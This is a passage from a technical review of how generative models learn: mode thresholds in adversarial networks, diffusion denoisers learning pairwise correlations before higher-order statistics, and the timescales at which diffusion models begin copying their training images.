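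The eigenvalues of that matrix take the place of the strengths s. The generator starts learning if the largest eigenvalue exceeds the threshold, and it learns every mode only if all the eigenvalues do. Correlations can therefore make weak features learnable. For example, if two independent features each have strength 0.8 and the threshold is 1, the generator learns neither. If the average product of their components is instead 0.5, the eigenvalues are 1.3 and 0.3, and the generator learns the features' sum but never their difference.

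If the generator assumes the wrong signal strengths, the correct solution can become unstable. The assumed strengths do not affect whether learning starts, as long as the generator's learning rate is lower than the discriminator's. With the settings of the successful run above, a generator that assumes a strength below 4.25 for the mode of strength 5 drifts away from perfect alignment. In another example, Bond and Doğan kept the strengths fixed and rotated only the directions to which the generator assigned them. Perfect recovery became unstable at a rotation of about 34 degrees.

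They also trained the linear generator on MNIST with signal strengths estimated separately for each digit class. After 120,000 steps, the combined angle to the leading data modes was 0.90, compared with 1.03 for a generator with equal strengths and the same total. The ranking of some alternatives reversed before about 60,000 steps, so a comparison at one checkpoint would have been misleading.

### Missing clusters

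The same ambiguity arises with clusters. In *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models*, Brandon, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) trained linear flows to carry one set of Gaussian clusters onto another. Both sets had the same number of clusters because a linear flow can't split a cluster.

One objective was the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages over the model's own samples rather than over data, so a cluster the model never samples has little influence on the loss. Some runs learned all the clusters, while others moved two starting clusters to the same target and missed another, even though the clusters had equal weight and the model could represent the full solution. Brandon and colleagues show that the incomplete solutions are stable, so further training doesn't fix them. They could steer a run towards either result by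 slightly changing the weights at an intermediate plateau.

With flow matching, the linear models had no stable incomplete solutions. Two-layer models still learned the clusters in order of their share of the data, and when the clusters were well separated, the learning time was inversely proportional to that share. A cluster with 1% of the data would therefore take about 90 times as long to learn as one with 90%. Brandon and colleagues use the term "effective collapse" for what happens when training stops before the smaller clusters are learned. In a small nonlinear network, the learning time grew more slowly as the share shrank, in proportion to the share to the power −0.72, for shares between 4% and 16%.

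### Telling a late mode from an excluded one

Training for longer can confirm that a mode was late, but it can't show that the model excludes the mode, because growth becomes arbitrarily slow just above a threshold. A more informative test is to start from a checkpoint where the mode is missing, add a small weight along it, and continue training. The weight should grow if the mode is late and shrink if the model excludes it, and the growth rate gives an estimate of the remaining time. In the adversarial model, the added weight has to go into the discriminator, because a small change to the generator alone neither grows nor shrinks at first.

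A second run should start from weights that already represent the mode well. If the mode persists in this run but a small added weight decays to zero in the first, the states with and without the mode are both stable, and training is trapped in the one without it, as in the reverse-divergence experiments. If the mode fades in both runs, the current settings prevent the model from learning it.

Changing the settings can then show why a mode is missing. In a linear variational autoencoder, an excluded mode should appear once βv drops below its variance. In the adversarial model, lowering both learning rates can make an excluded mode appear, but it delays a mode that is already well above the threshold.

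## Non-Gaussian data: pairwise correlations before higher-order structure

Linear denoisers, linear autoencoders and single-layer adversarial networks depend only on the means of their data and the covariances between pairs of pixels. A Gaussian clone of a photograph collection has the same means and covariances, but its samples are cloudy patterns without objects or sharp edges. Photographs differ from these patterns in their higher-order statistics, which are averages of products of three or more pixel values.

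### What the covariance misses

Consider two datasets of two-pixel images, with pixel values measured from the mean. The first contains (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The second contains (√2, 0), (−√2, 0), (0, √2) and (0, −√2). In both, each pixel has variance 1 and the covariance is 0, so a linear denoiser trains identically on the two. But the pixels are independent in the first dataset, while in the second, whenever one pixel differs from its mean, the other equals its mean.

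The fourth cumulant detects this difference. For four variables with zero mean, it is

κ(a, b, c, d) = E[abcd] − E[ab]E[cd] − E[ac]E[bd] − E[ad]E[bc].

The three subtracted terms are what the average of abcd would be for Gaussian variables with the same covariances, so the fourth cumulant of Gaussian data is zero. The same variable can appear more than once. Using each of the two pixels twice gives 0 for the first dataset and −1 for the second. Using a single variable y four times gives

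κ₄ = E[y⁴] − 3(E[y²])².

A variable that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has κ₄ = 1 − 3 = −2, although its mean and variance match those of a standard Gaussian.

The subtraction matters because the raw average E[y⁴] mostly reflects the variance. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) analyses a single unit that learns to separate two classes. A correction based on the fourth cumulant within each class moved the unit towards the best possible classifier, but the same calculation with the raw fourth moment gave a correction in the wrong direction.

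Adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² raises the variance but leaves κ₄ unchanged. For the ±1 variable, the ratio of κ₄ to the squared variance shrinks from −2 to −2/(1 + σ²)², which is −0.5 at σ = 1 and −0.02 at σ = 3. Noise therefore obscures non-Gaussian structure faster than it obscures variance, so a denoiser can gain little from such structure at high noise levels.

### Testing a denoiser on Gaussian clones

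Refinetti and colleagues coined the term "distributional simplicity bias" for neural networks' tendency to use means and pairwise correlations before higher-order statistics. They trained an image classifier, ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 photographs and on synthetic versions of the dataset, called clones, then tested each trained network on real photographs. For about the first 50 training steps, a clone with one Gaussian per class led to the same accuracy as the real data. Clones generated by adversarial networks and a diffusion model also reproduce some higher-order statistics, and they matched the real data's accuracy for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps, respectively.

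Bardone and colleagues turned the test round for diffusion models, training on real images and testing on clones. They trained a U-Net on greyscale CIFAR-10 images in batches of 100, using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. During training they measured how well the network predicted the noise added to three kinds of test image:

- real photographs
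- a full Gaussian clone with the photographs' mean and covariance
- a mean-only clone, which has the right mean but independent pixels of equal variance

At the start, the loss was the same on the photographs, the mean-only clone and the full clone. The loss on the mean-only clone then stopped improving, while the other two continued to fall together. After about 1,000 steps, those two also separated, and the network denoised the photographs better than the full clone.

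Linear denoisers have exactly the same loss on a dataset and its full clone, which is the first reason to read equal loss as reliance on pairwise correlations. A network that used edges to locate the noise would do better on photographs, which contain edges, than on the clone. When a network's loss on photographs falls below its loss on the clone, it must therefore be using information that the covariance does not contain.

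Equal losses alone are weaker evidence, because an untrained network that always predicts zero noise also has equal losses on every dataset. The informative period is when the network already does worse on the mean-only clone but equally well on the photographs and the full clone, because by then it must be using correlations between pixels. Differences between the photographs and the full clone could in principle cancel in the average loss, but they would have to keep cancelling as the network changed. Bardone and colleagues got the same result when they measured the loss at a fixed noise level, and they found the same order on 80 × 80 greyscale CelebA faces, with noisier curves.

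In the score comparisons by Wang and Vastola, networks likewise resembled a single Gaussian before they resembled mixtures of clusters. Üre, Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data*, trained a classifier to tell Gaussian samples from artificial data with adjustable higher cumulants. The classifier relied on the mean and covariance of the artificial data early in training, and began to use the higher cumulants only later.

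Distributional simplicity bias is distinct from frequency bias and from spectral bias, which concerns only the modes of the covariance. *Position* (2026) cautions that distributional simplicity bias might arise simply because networks favour patterns that occur unusually often in their training data, and these patterns happen to be easy to describe with low-order statistics. Similar orderings occur by polynomial degree in kernel models and by the length of word sequences in language models (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

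### A dataset with a direction hidden from the covariance

To explain the order, Bardone and colleagues use artificial data in which one direction stands out in the covariance and another only in the fourth cumulant. They took this "mixed cumulant model" from Bardone and Goldt (2024), in *Sliding Down the Stairs*, who had introduced it for classification. Each example has the form

x = √βᵤ g u + √βᵥ s v + z,

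where u and v are perpendicular directions of length one. The latent variable g is a standard Gaussian, and s is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The background noise z has variance 1 in every direction except v, where its variance is 1 − βᵥ. This reduction exactly offsets the variance that s adds.

| Direction | Variance | Fourth cumulant |
|---|---|---|
| u | 1 + βᵤ | 0 |
| v | 1 | −2βᵥ² |
| Any direction perpendicular to both | 1 | 0 |

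If g and s are independent, v is indistinguishable from a background direction in the covariance matrix. But when βᵥ = 1, every example has a component of exactly +1 or −1 along v, so the data form two clusters. Bardone and colleagues compare u to a broad, low-frequency pattern in an image and v to a small local filter that responds to an edge.

The denoiser has one hidden unit with a weight vector w of length one. It estimates the score as

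S(x) = −x − φ(w·x)w,

where φ is a nonlinear activation function. The term −x is the exact score of a standard Gaussian, so the unit only has to correct it in one direction. If βᵤ = 0 and βᵥ = 1, a suitable φ makes the estimate exact when w = v. Training uses a new example at every step and rescales w to length one afterwards. The noising process shrinks each example by e^(−t) and adds noise of variance 1 − e^(−2t), which keeps a variance of 1 at 1.

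### The diffusion information exponent

Bardone and colleagues measure how the data differ from a standard Gaussian with Hermite polynomials. The first four are

h₁ = y, h₂ = y² − 1, h₃ = y³ − 3y and h₄ = y⁴ − 6y² + 3.

Each of these polynomials averages to zero when y is a standard Gaussian. Along u, the average of h₁ is zero, but the average of h₂ equals the extra variance. Along v, the averages of h₁, h₂ and h₃ are zero, and the average of h₄ equals the fourth cumulant, which is −2e^(−4t) after noising if βᵥ = 1.

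A difference in the data affects training only if the gradient responds to it. In this model the gradient depends on the activation through

F(y) = φ″ − φφ′ − φ − yφ′.

The diffusion information exponent k is the smallest order at which the data have a non-zero kth Hermite coefficient and F has a non-zero (k − 1)th coefficient. With a suitable activation, k is 2 for u and 4 for v. With the linear activation φ(y) = −y, F reduces to y, whose third Hermite coefficient is zero, so a linear unit can learn u but not v.

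### Why learning order k takes about d^(k−1) samples

The overlap α is the cosine of the angle between w and the direction to be learned. In d dimensions, a random starting vector has an overlap of about 1/√d, or 0.1 for d = 100.

Suppose v is the only special direction. The fourth cumulant of the data along w is then α⁴ times the fourth cumulant along v, because each of the four factors in the average contributes one factor of α. At an overlap of 0.1, only one ten-thousandth of the signal remains. For u, the extra variance along w is α² times its full value, so 1% remains. The loss changes in proportion to α^k and its slope in proportion to α^(k−1), so early in training

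dα/dτ = cα^(k−1),

with a constant c that depends on the data and the activation.

For k = 2 the overlap grows exponentially. With c = 1, it rises from 0.1 to 0.5 in 1.6 units of time. For k = 4 the same rise takes 48 units, and the first doubling, from 0.1 to 0.2, takes 37.5 of them. For any k above 2, an overlap that starts at 1/√d takes about d^((k−2)/2) units of time to become large.

The number of samples also depends on the step size η. After n steps, the training time is ηn, so

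ηn ≈ d^((k−2)/2).

Meanwhile, each random example pushes α up or down by an amount of order η, and after n steps these pushes add up to about η√n. They must stay below the starting overlap, or randomness will erase it:

η√n ≲ 1/√d.

Dividing the first condition by the second gives √n ≳ d^((k−1)/2), so n ≳ d^(k−1). For k = 2, the required time is proportional to ln d instead of constant, which raises the required n to about d(ln d)². Bardone and colleagues prove thresholds that match this estimate up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that, with suitably small steps, the overlap stays near zero when there are substantially fewer samples.

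The next table leaves out constant factors. Its second row is for greyscale CIFAR-10 images, which have 32 × 32 pixels.

| Dimension d | Starting overlap | Covariance direction, d(ln d)² | Cumulant direction, d³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 2,100 | 1 million |
| 1,024 | 0.03 | 49,000 | 1.1 billion |

The cubic sample requirement applies to this training method, not to every algorithm. Bardone and colleagues cite results suggesting that d^(k/2) samples, or d² here, could be enough for an efficient algorithm, and they expect that smoothing the loss could bring gradient descent closer to that number.

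### Correlated latent variables

When both directions are present, the unit's overlaps with them influence each other. Bardone and Goldt approximate their early growth by

dαᵤ/dτ = aαᵤ + bαᵥ,

dαᵥ/dτ = bαᵤ + cαᵥ³ − aαᵤ²αᵥ.

The denoiser's equations have the same form, with different constants. The constant b is zero if g and s are independent, and positive if they tend to have the same sign.

With b = 0, learning u does not help the unit find v. The last term reduces αᵥ, because w has a fixed length and turning towards u turns it away from other directions. If a = c = 1 and both overlaps are 0.1, the growth and the reduction cancel, and the reduction gets larger as αᵤ increases. Bardone and colleagues prove that for small enough steps the overlap with v stays near zero until the number of samples reaches the order of d³, whereas a number nearly linear in d is enough to learn u.

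When b is positive, the growth of αᵥ no longer relies on αᵥ³, which is tiny. With a = b = c = 1 and both overlaps at 0.1, αᵥ grows at a rate of 0.1. Both overlaps become large after on the order of d(ln d)² samples, so most of the gap between the two directions disappears.

The correlation has this effect because it gives the leading eigenvector of the covariance a component along v. For example, let βᵤ = βᵥ = 1 and let s be the sign of g. The average of gs is then 0.80, and in the plane of u and v the covariance matrix has rows (2, 0.80) and (0.80, 1). Its leading eigenvector has an overlap of 0.87 with u and 0.48 with v. A unit that learned only this eigenvector would raise its overlap with v from 0.1 to 0.48, which makes the cubic term more than 100 times as large.

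Correlation between the latent variables g and s also makes the network use higher-order statistics, such as the fourth cumulant, sooner. Bardone and Goldt trained a two-layer classifier on 128-dimensional data and tested it on Gaussian data with the same covariance, including the part due to the correlation. The losses on the original and Gaussian data separated after about 10,000 steps when the latent variables were correlated, compared with more than a million when they were independent. Giving u and v an overlap while keeping g and s independent did not have this effect.

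The proof for correlated variables also requires the starting overlaps with u and v to have the same sign, which holds in half of all runs. If the signs differ, the correlation pushes both overlaps towards zero. Bardone and Goldt did not see this problem in wide networks, where some units are likely to start with matching signs.

### How well the theory fits practical networks

The cubic formula for an isolated cumulant direction gives about a billion examples, far more than the 100,000 images (two passes through the CIFAR-10 training set) that the U-Net processed in its first 1,000 steps. Even d² would be about a million. Bardone and colleagues attribute the gap to the artificial separation of higher-order structure from the covariance. They explain that the features of real images are typically tied together, so complex ones are learned faster than the worst case suggests.

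The correlated case is closer, at about 49,000 examples before constant factors, but the constants are unknown and a one-unit denoiser is very different from a U-Net. For example, a U-Net applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so it has many chances to learn a local pattern from each image. The theory is a better guide to the order in which networks learn the two kinds of statistics than to the time between them.

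The one-unit model also depends on rescaling w after every step. Bardone and colleagues prove that without this constraint, for many activation functions, both the length of w and its overlap with v stay close to zero or shrink towards it. While w is nearly perpendicular to v, the data along w are close to a standard Gaussian, and the term −x already gives the score of that distribution. Any output from the unit then adds error, so gradient descent reduces the loss by shrinking w. The signal that could turn w towards v is proportional to α³ and is too weak to prevent the shrinking. This happens even with the activation function that would make the denoiser exact at w = v.

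Wider networks can avoid this collapse. In 100 dimensions, two-layer autoencoders trained with Adam learned the hidden direction even with activation functions for which the theory predicts that a single unit would collapse. Their success did not depend on Adam, because a network with 100 hidden units also succeeded under ordinary stochastic gradient descent, while a network with one hidden unit remained stuck even under Adam. Bardone and colleagues suggest that the units in a wide network may repel one another, which would counteract the shrinking, but they have not shown this. Greater depth helped networks with tanh or sigmoid activations, which level off for large inputs, but networks with squared rectified activations stopped finding the direction as they became deeper.

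### From the score to the samples

Bardone and colleagues analyse how the denoiser learns the score, but they do not analyse the samples it would generate. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (Cui, Pehlevan and Lu, 2025) derives equations for both the learning and the generated samples. The denoiser is a nonlinear autoencoder with a few hidden units and a skip connection, which adds a trainable multiple b of the noisy input to the output. The data are mixtures of Gaussian clusters, and the number of training examples is proportional to the dimension d.

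The equations track the overlaps between the hidden units and the cluster centres, and how much the data vary along the units' weights. During generation, the samples evolve nonlinearly only in the few directions that these weights span. In all other directions, the samples are Gaussian with equal variance, which depends on b.

In one case, a single hidden unit learned to generate two clusters, and the distance between the generated and true distributions fell steadily during training. A number of training examples proportional to d can be enough because the gap between the clusters adds variance along the line joining them. In the mixed cumulant model, by contrast, lower background noise along v cancels this extra variance.

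Cui and colleagues also trained a denoiser with two hidden units on a Gaussian with the covariance of MNIST sevens. The generated distribution first stretched along the leading mode and split into two clusters. From a training time of about 1.8, both clusters stretched along the second mode, and the horizontal bar that some people draw through a seven appeared in the samples. The training data had only one cluster, so the split came from the network's architecture. Clusters in a model's early samples are therefore not enough to show that it has learned higher-order statistics.

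After training, the generated distribution was still much too narrow. Cui and colleagues trace this to the skip connection, which multiplies every direction by the same factor b. If training uses a single noise level halfway between noise and data, b approaches 2m/(1 + m), where m is the average mode variance. Image data have a few large mode variances and many small ones, so m is small. For m = 0.1, b is 0.18, whereas the best linear denoiser would multiply a mode of variance 10 by 1.82. Cui and colleagues suggest fixing b at a larger value instead of training it.

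Both solvable models of nonlinear denoisers assume a new example at every training step, so neither can memorise a training set. Maillard and Goldt leave open how learning non-Gaussian statistics affects memorisation.

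## Finite training sets: shared structure before individual examples

A diffusion model that minimised its loss exactly on a finite dataset would only reproduce its training images. A sufficiently flexible network can therefore generate new images only if training stops short of the minimum, so it matters whether the network learns what the images have in common before it learns the individual images.

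### The exact minimum on a finite dataset

With n training images x₁, …, xₙ, the noisy images at noise level σ form n Gaussian clusters, one around each training image. The ideal denoiser still averages the clean images that could have led to the noisy one, but now there are only n candidates:

D(x; σ) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with wₖ proportional to exp(−‖x − xₖ‖²/2σ²).

The weights sum to one. As σ falls, nearly all the weight moves to the training image closest to x, and the sampler ends on that image.

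The four two-pixel images used earlier, (8, 8), (2, 2), (6, 4) and (4, 6), illustrate the change. The table gives the estimates for the noisy image (7, 7). The two pixels are equal in every estimate.

| Noise level σ | Ideal linear denoiser | Exact minimum on the four images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.53 | 5.60 |
| 1 | 6.80 | 7.89 |
| 0.5 | 6.95 | 8.00 |

At σ = 5 the two denoisers almost agree, because so much noise blurs the four images into one cloud. At σ = 0.5 the exact minimum returns the training image (8, 8).

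Sampling with the exact minimum of the training loss reproduces training images unless the number of images, n, grows exponentially with the data dimension (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, 2025). Practical networks stop copying at far smaller n. One possible reason is that they have too few parameters to represent the minimum. The optimiser may also play a part. *Taking a Big Step* (2025) shows that a learning rate that stays large prevents full memorisation in two-layer networks trained on one-dimensional data. Bonnaire and colleagues argue that the main reason is instead how long memorisation takes.

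### Two timescales in a face generator

Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets with four million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale CelebA faces of 32 × 32 pixels. At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 samples and measured the Fréchet Inception Distance. They also counted copies, defined as samples whose distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of their distance to the second nearest.

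The samples reached their best quality after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image, so it started later with larger datasets. When Bonnaire and colleagues divided training time by the number of training images, n, and scaled each copying curve by its final value, the curves for different datasets coincided. A network therefore generates good new faces between about 100,000 and 300n steps.

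| Training images n | Good samples from step | Copying from step | Length of window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 100,000 | 77,000 | none |
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 307,000 | 207,000 |
| 32,768 | 100,000 | 9.8 million | 9.7 million |

With 256 training images, the network starts copying them before its samples are good. By estimate, it takes roughly 330 images before there is a period in training when the samples are good but not yet copies. A run with 1,024 images fits this estimate, with no copies among its samples at 190,000 steps and 47.2% copies at 1.62 million steps.

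Signs of memorization appear in the loss before they appear in the samples. At low noise, the training and test losses are nearly identical at first, which suggests that the network has learned nothing specific to its training set. They then separate at a time that is also proportional to n, and the first copies appear later.

The time to good samples and the time to copying were both inversely proportional to network width in networks with 1 million to 16 million parameters, so the number of images needed for a window between them barely changed. Bonnaire and colleagues also found the two phases in a small network trained on two Gaussian clusters in eight dimensions, where they could estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. Switching to Adam shortened both phases but left the memorisation time proportional to n.

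### Why individual examples take longer

To explain the two timescales, Bonnaire and colleagues solved a model with p random features. It estimates the score as

S(x) = A φ(Wx/√d)/√p,

where φ is a nonlinear activation function and d is the data dimension. The weights W are random and stay fixed, so training adjusts only A. The loss is then quadratic in A, as it is for a one-layer linear denoiser, and gradient flow again gives exponential curves. The speeds depend on the p × p feature correlation matrix U, which averages the products φφᵀ over the training images and the noise. Along an eigenvector of U with eigenvalue u, the distance from the final weights shrinks as

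e^(−2Δu(d/p)τ),

where Δ is the noise variance. Up to a factor of 2, the learning time is therefore p/(dΔu).

In high dimensions, each feature behaves like a linear function of the input plus a random remainder. The linear parts of all p features depend on the same d input coordinates. Every image contributes to the same d directions of U, so averaging over more images does not weaken them. The corresponding eigenvalues are of order p/d, so the time needed to learn these directions does not depend on n.

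Part of the remainder is the same for all noisy versions of one image but differs from image to image. If each of its p entries has variance v², its squared length is v²p. The vectors for different images are nearly perpendicular when p is much larger than n, and each image supplies only 1/n of the average. Each image therefore adds an eigenvalue of about v²p/n, with a learning time of

(p/d)/(Δv²p/n) = n/(dΔv²).

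The number of features cancels, and the time is proportional to n. What all images share affects the loss equally however many images there are, while the details specific to one image affect only 1/n of it.

Random matrix theory confirms that the eigenvalues form two groups when p is much larger than n and n is much larger than d. In simulations with d = 100 and p = 6,400, the training and test losses separated at the predicted time for n between 400 and 3,200. If n exceeds p, the model can no longer represent the memorising solution. The data in this model have the same variance in every direction, so the delay does not depend on differences in variance between modes.

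### The same split in a kernel

Random features are a special architecture. Urfin and colleagues looked for the same two groups in a matrix that exists for any network. The neural tangent kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a small gradient step on the input x′ changes the network's output at x. Given n images with m noisy copies of each, the Gram matrix G lists K for every pair of the nm noisy inputs. If e stands for the network's errors on those inputs, gradient flow gives

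de/dτ = −(d/nm) G e.

In the lazy regime G stays constant, and the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue g disappears over a time of about nm/(dg).

When n is proportional to d and several times larger, the relevant eigenvalues fall into two groups. The generalisation eigenvalues are of order nm/d, because all nm inputs vary along the same data modes. They give learning times of order 1, shorter for modes with more variance. The memorisation eigenvalues are of order m, because only the m copies of a single image reinforce one another. Their eigenvectors involve the differences between noise draws for the same image. The learning time for this group is nm/(dm) = n/d, as in the random-feature model.

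With more data, the kernel can learn more than linear functions. If n lies well between d^k and d^(k+1), Urfin and colleagues find about d^q/q! generalisation eigenvalues for each polynomial degree q up to k, with learning times of order d^(q−1). The memorisation time is still n/d. The next table omits constants and uses d = 100 and n = 100,000.

| What the kernel learns | Number of eigenvalues | Eigenvalue divided by m | Learning time |
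|---|---|---|---|
| Linear functions | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Quadratic functions | 5,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Individual examples | 5,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

With only 1,000 images, memorisation would begin at a time of about 10, and the kernel would have too few examples to learn the quadratic functions. A larger dataset therefore delays memorisation and lets the model learn more before it begins. The result assumes that the kernel's eigenfunctions are polynomials sorted by degree. It describes a fixed kernel, so it is separate from the d³ sample requirement for a single trained unit. At any fixed k, the kernel can only approximate the memorising solution, so memorisation in this theory is partial.

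Urfin and colleagues also calculated how much late training harms the learned score when all modes have equal variance. They split the score's error into a bias, which is the error of the learned score averaged over many training sets, and a variance between training sets. At the best stopping point, both shrink as n/d grows. At the end of training, the variance still shrinks as n/d grows, but the bias stays the same. Ordinary kernel regression, which uses one noisy copy of each image, does not have this persistent bias.

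### Does repetition cause memorisation?

Bonnaire and colleagues write that memorisation is not due to data repetition, while Urfin and colleagues trace the memorisation eigenvalues to repeated noising of the same images. The two statements are about different kinds of repetition.

Bonnaire and colleagues ruled out the possibility that copying simply begins after a fixed number of viewings per image. With batches of 512, copying after 300n steps means that the network has processed each image about 154,000 times, whatever the value of n above 512, so a fixed number of viewings would explain the timing equally well. They therefore trained on the full dataset at every step, with n from 128 to 512, so that the number of viewings equalled the number of steps. The memorisation time still grew in proportion to n, which means that images in a larger dataset needed more viewings before the network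 copied them.

Urfin and colleagues instead compare training on one noisy copy of each image with training on several. With one copy, training is ordinary regression with an independent input for each target, and the memorisation group is absent. With several copies, the group appears and memorisation becomes possible. The number of copies, m, does not affect when memorisation happens, because m multiplies both the memorisation eigenvalues and the number of inputs. The timing depends instead on the size of the dataset. The equations of Bonnaire and colleagues average over all possible noise from the beginning, which corresponds to infinite m, so they also contain the memorisation group.

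As a simplification, the kernel theory fixes the m noise patterns at the start. Real training draws new noise each time it visits an example, so m grows as training goes on.

### Removing the memorisation eigenvalues

If the small eigenvalues of the Gram matrix cause copying, a model without them should not copy. Urfin and colleagues tested this on greyscale CelebA faces with the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. They used eight noisy copies of each image and kept only the r largest eigenvalues, which roughly corresponds to stopping training early.

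Image quality improved at about the same r for every dataset size, but the r at which copying began was proportional to the dataset size n. For the larger datasets, the test error was lowest near r = n. With 3,072 images, a small r gave blurred faces, and intermediate values gave sharper faces that differed from the corresponding training images in gender, accessories and hairstyle. With all 24,576 eigenvalues, every displayed sample reproduced a training image. The test for copying started generation from the same noise patterns used in training, so it shows what the kernel has stored but may overstate how often fresh noise would lead to a copy.

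When n is proportional to d, the theory predicts d eigenvalues in the generalisation group, which is 1,024 for these images, but the experiment found n. Urfin and colleagues suggest that the steep spectrum and low intrinsic dimension of photographs explain the difference, but they have not derived the number n, and they call for more realistic data models. The test error was lowest when the model kept about n of these eigenvalues, so the corresponding directions must mostly carry structure that also helps with new images, even though one eigenvalue per training image might suggest memorisation.

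In a second experiment, Urfin and colleagues trained an ordinary U-Net, whose kernel changes during training, on 256 faces and recomputed the eigenvalues as it learned. The gap at the n-th eigenvalue was present at the start and became sharper, even as the share of copied samples rose from 0 to 0.86. They then repeated the training with a penalty on the squared weights. In the lazy regime, a penalty of strength γ adds γ to every eigenvalue of G in the solution, which suppresses directions with eigenvalues below γ and hardly affects those well above it. They kept γ equal to the current n-th eigenvalue. With the penalty, the share of copies stayed at zero for 10,000 steps, compared with about 0.5 without it, and the test loss was no worse.

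This is good evidence that the small eigenvalues matter outside the lazy regime. It isn't conclusive, because a weight penalty can affect a U-Net in other ways, and 10,000 steps are too few to tell whether the penalty prevents copying or only delays it.

### Overfitting without copying

At about the same time as Urfin and colleagues, Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues analysed lazy training, using an exact average over the noise and taking n proportional to d. Their main addition is a distinction between overfitting, where the training loss goes to zero, and memorisation, where the model generates its training images.

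In the paper's units, the denoiser learns the training set's covariance over a time of order d, starting with the leading modes. Over a time of order n, it also develops narrow bumps around the noisy versions of each training image. The bumps correct the remaining errors on those inputs and have almost no effect elsewhere. Once the bumps form, preserving the image through the linear part of the denoiser no longer lowers the training loss. The linear part then drifts towards treating every deviation from the mean as noise, and in effect loses the covariance it had learned. The denoiser reaches the exact minimum of the training loss only after a time longer than any fixed power of d.

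The error on new images reflects these stages. Suppose that every mode has variance 1 and the noise level is σ = 0.5.

| Denoiser | Output for a new noisy image | Squared error per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal linear denoiser | a shrunken version of the input | 0.2 |
| Overfitted kernel | the mean image | 1 |
| Exact minimum | the nearest training image | 2 |

The exact minimum does worst because, in high dimensions, even the nearest training image is almost unrelated to the new one, so that training image's own variance adds to the error.

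The overfitted kernel does not generate copies, because a sampling path that starts from fresh noise stays nearly perpendicular to every training image and misses the bumps. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove this for training times up to just below d^(7/6). As the model loses what it learned about the covariance, its near-Gaussian samples should shrink towards the mean image. A training loss near zero therefore does not show that a model will reproduce its data, although the samples in this case are poor anyway.

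In all of the kernel theories, overfitting begins later than the learning of shared structure by a factor of about n/d. The theories differ in how well they explain when U-Nets start copying training examples. In the experiments of Bonnaire and colleagues, copies appeared a moderate delay after overfitting began, on a timescale still proportional to n. This is far sooner than the theory of Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues allows. That theory leaves out convolutions and feature learning, either of which could account for the difference.

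### Linear denoisers with too few examples

A linear denoiser can fit chance features of a small training set, even though it cannot memorise individual images. Once the mean is subtracted, 256 images of 1,024 pixels span at most 255 directions. The training set has no variance in the other 769, although the population does. Merger and Goldt show that these directions without variance are the main source of overfitting when the number of images, n, is smaller than the number of pixels, d.

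Their network predicts the noise and starts with zero weights, so its denoiser at first returns the noisy image unchanged. In the notation used for linear denoisers, every mode starts at w = 1 and then follows the usual equation, with the variance in the training set in place of λ. In an empty direction that variance is zero, which gives

w = e^(−2ησ²τ).

If the true variance in this direction is 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the best value of w for new images is 0.29. With 2η = 1, w passes this value at τ = 5 and continues towards zero, removing real variation together with the noise. A direction with a training variance of 1 converges five times as fast. The most harmful directions therefore train slowest, so early stopping helps even in a model that cannot copy.

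Merger and Goldt found that a steeper spectrum delays the best stopping time and makes the test loss rise more gently afterwards. It also makes overfitting less severe, since the missing directions would have had little variance. A weight penalty effectively adds a constant c to all the variances, so the model no longer assigns zero variance to the missing directions. Too large a constant hides real structure, and the best c is smaller for larger datasets and steeper spectra.

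When the number of training examples n exceeds the dimension d, the Kullback–Leibler divergence per dimension is about d/(4n), or 0.025 for ten examples per dimension. It doesn't depend on the mode variances, because sampling errors in the ratio of generated to true variance are equally large for strong and weak modes.

Squared error in pixels again gives little weight to errors in the weak modes. Merger and Goldt compared the usual loss for predicting the noise with the loss for predicting the clean image. For steep spectra, the image loss was nearly the same for small and large datasets, although the noise loss and the divergence differed considerably.

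### Separate training sets, similar images

If a network learns shared structure first, two networks trained on different images from the same source should turn the same noise into similar images until they begin to memorise their training images. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) split a face dataset into two non-overlapping sets of 30,000 images. They trained a U-Net and a diffusion transformer on each set, then generated images from the same initial noise with all four networks. The networks produced similar faces, which were closer to one another than to the nearest training images.

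Much of this agreement comes from the mean and covariance, which are almost the same in both halves. With each half's own mean and covariance, the Gaussian sampling formula gave nearly identical images for the two halves, and these images resembled the faces the networks generated. When Wang and colleagues instead split the data so that the halves had different means or variances along a leading mode, the networks trained on them agreed much less.

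With finite data, the two covariance matrices still differ slightly. Wang and colleagues show that, on average, the effect on an optimal linear denoiser is the same as replacing the noise variance σ² with a larger value κ, which solves

κ − σ² = (κ/n) × [λ₁/(λ₁ + κ) + λ₂/(λ₂ + κ) + …],

with one term for each mode. The denoiser then multiplies a mode by λ/(λ + κ) instead of λ/(λ + σ²). As an example, take as many images as dimensions, with half of the modes at variance 1 and half at 0.01. For σ² = 0.01, κ is 0.027. The factor for the strong modes falls only from 0.99 to 0.97, but the factor for the weak modes falls from 0.50 to 0.27. A small dataset makes the denoiser treat real but weak variation as noise, and it pulls the generated images towards the mean.

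In the linear theory, the disagreement between two models along the strong modes starts to fall as soon as the datasets grow, but their disagreement along the weak modes stays about the same until the datasets are much larger. Fine detail therefore needs more examples to become reproducible, as well as longer training.

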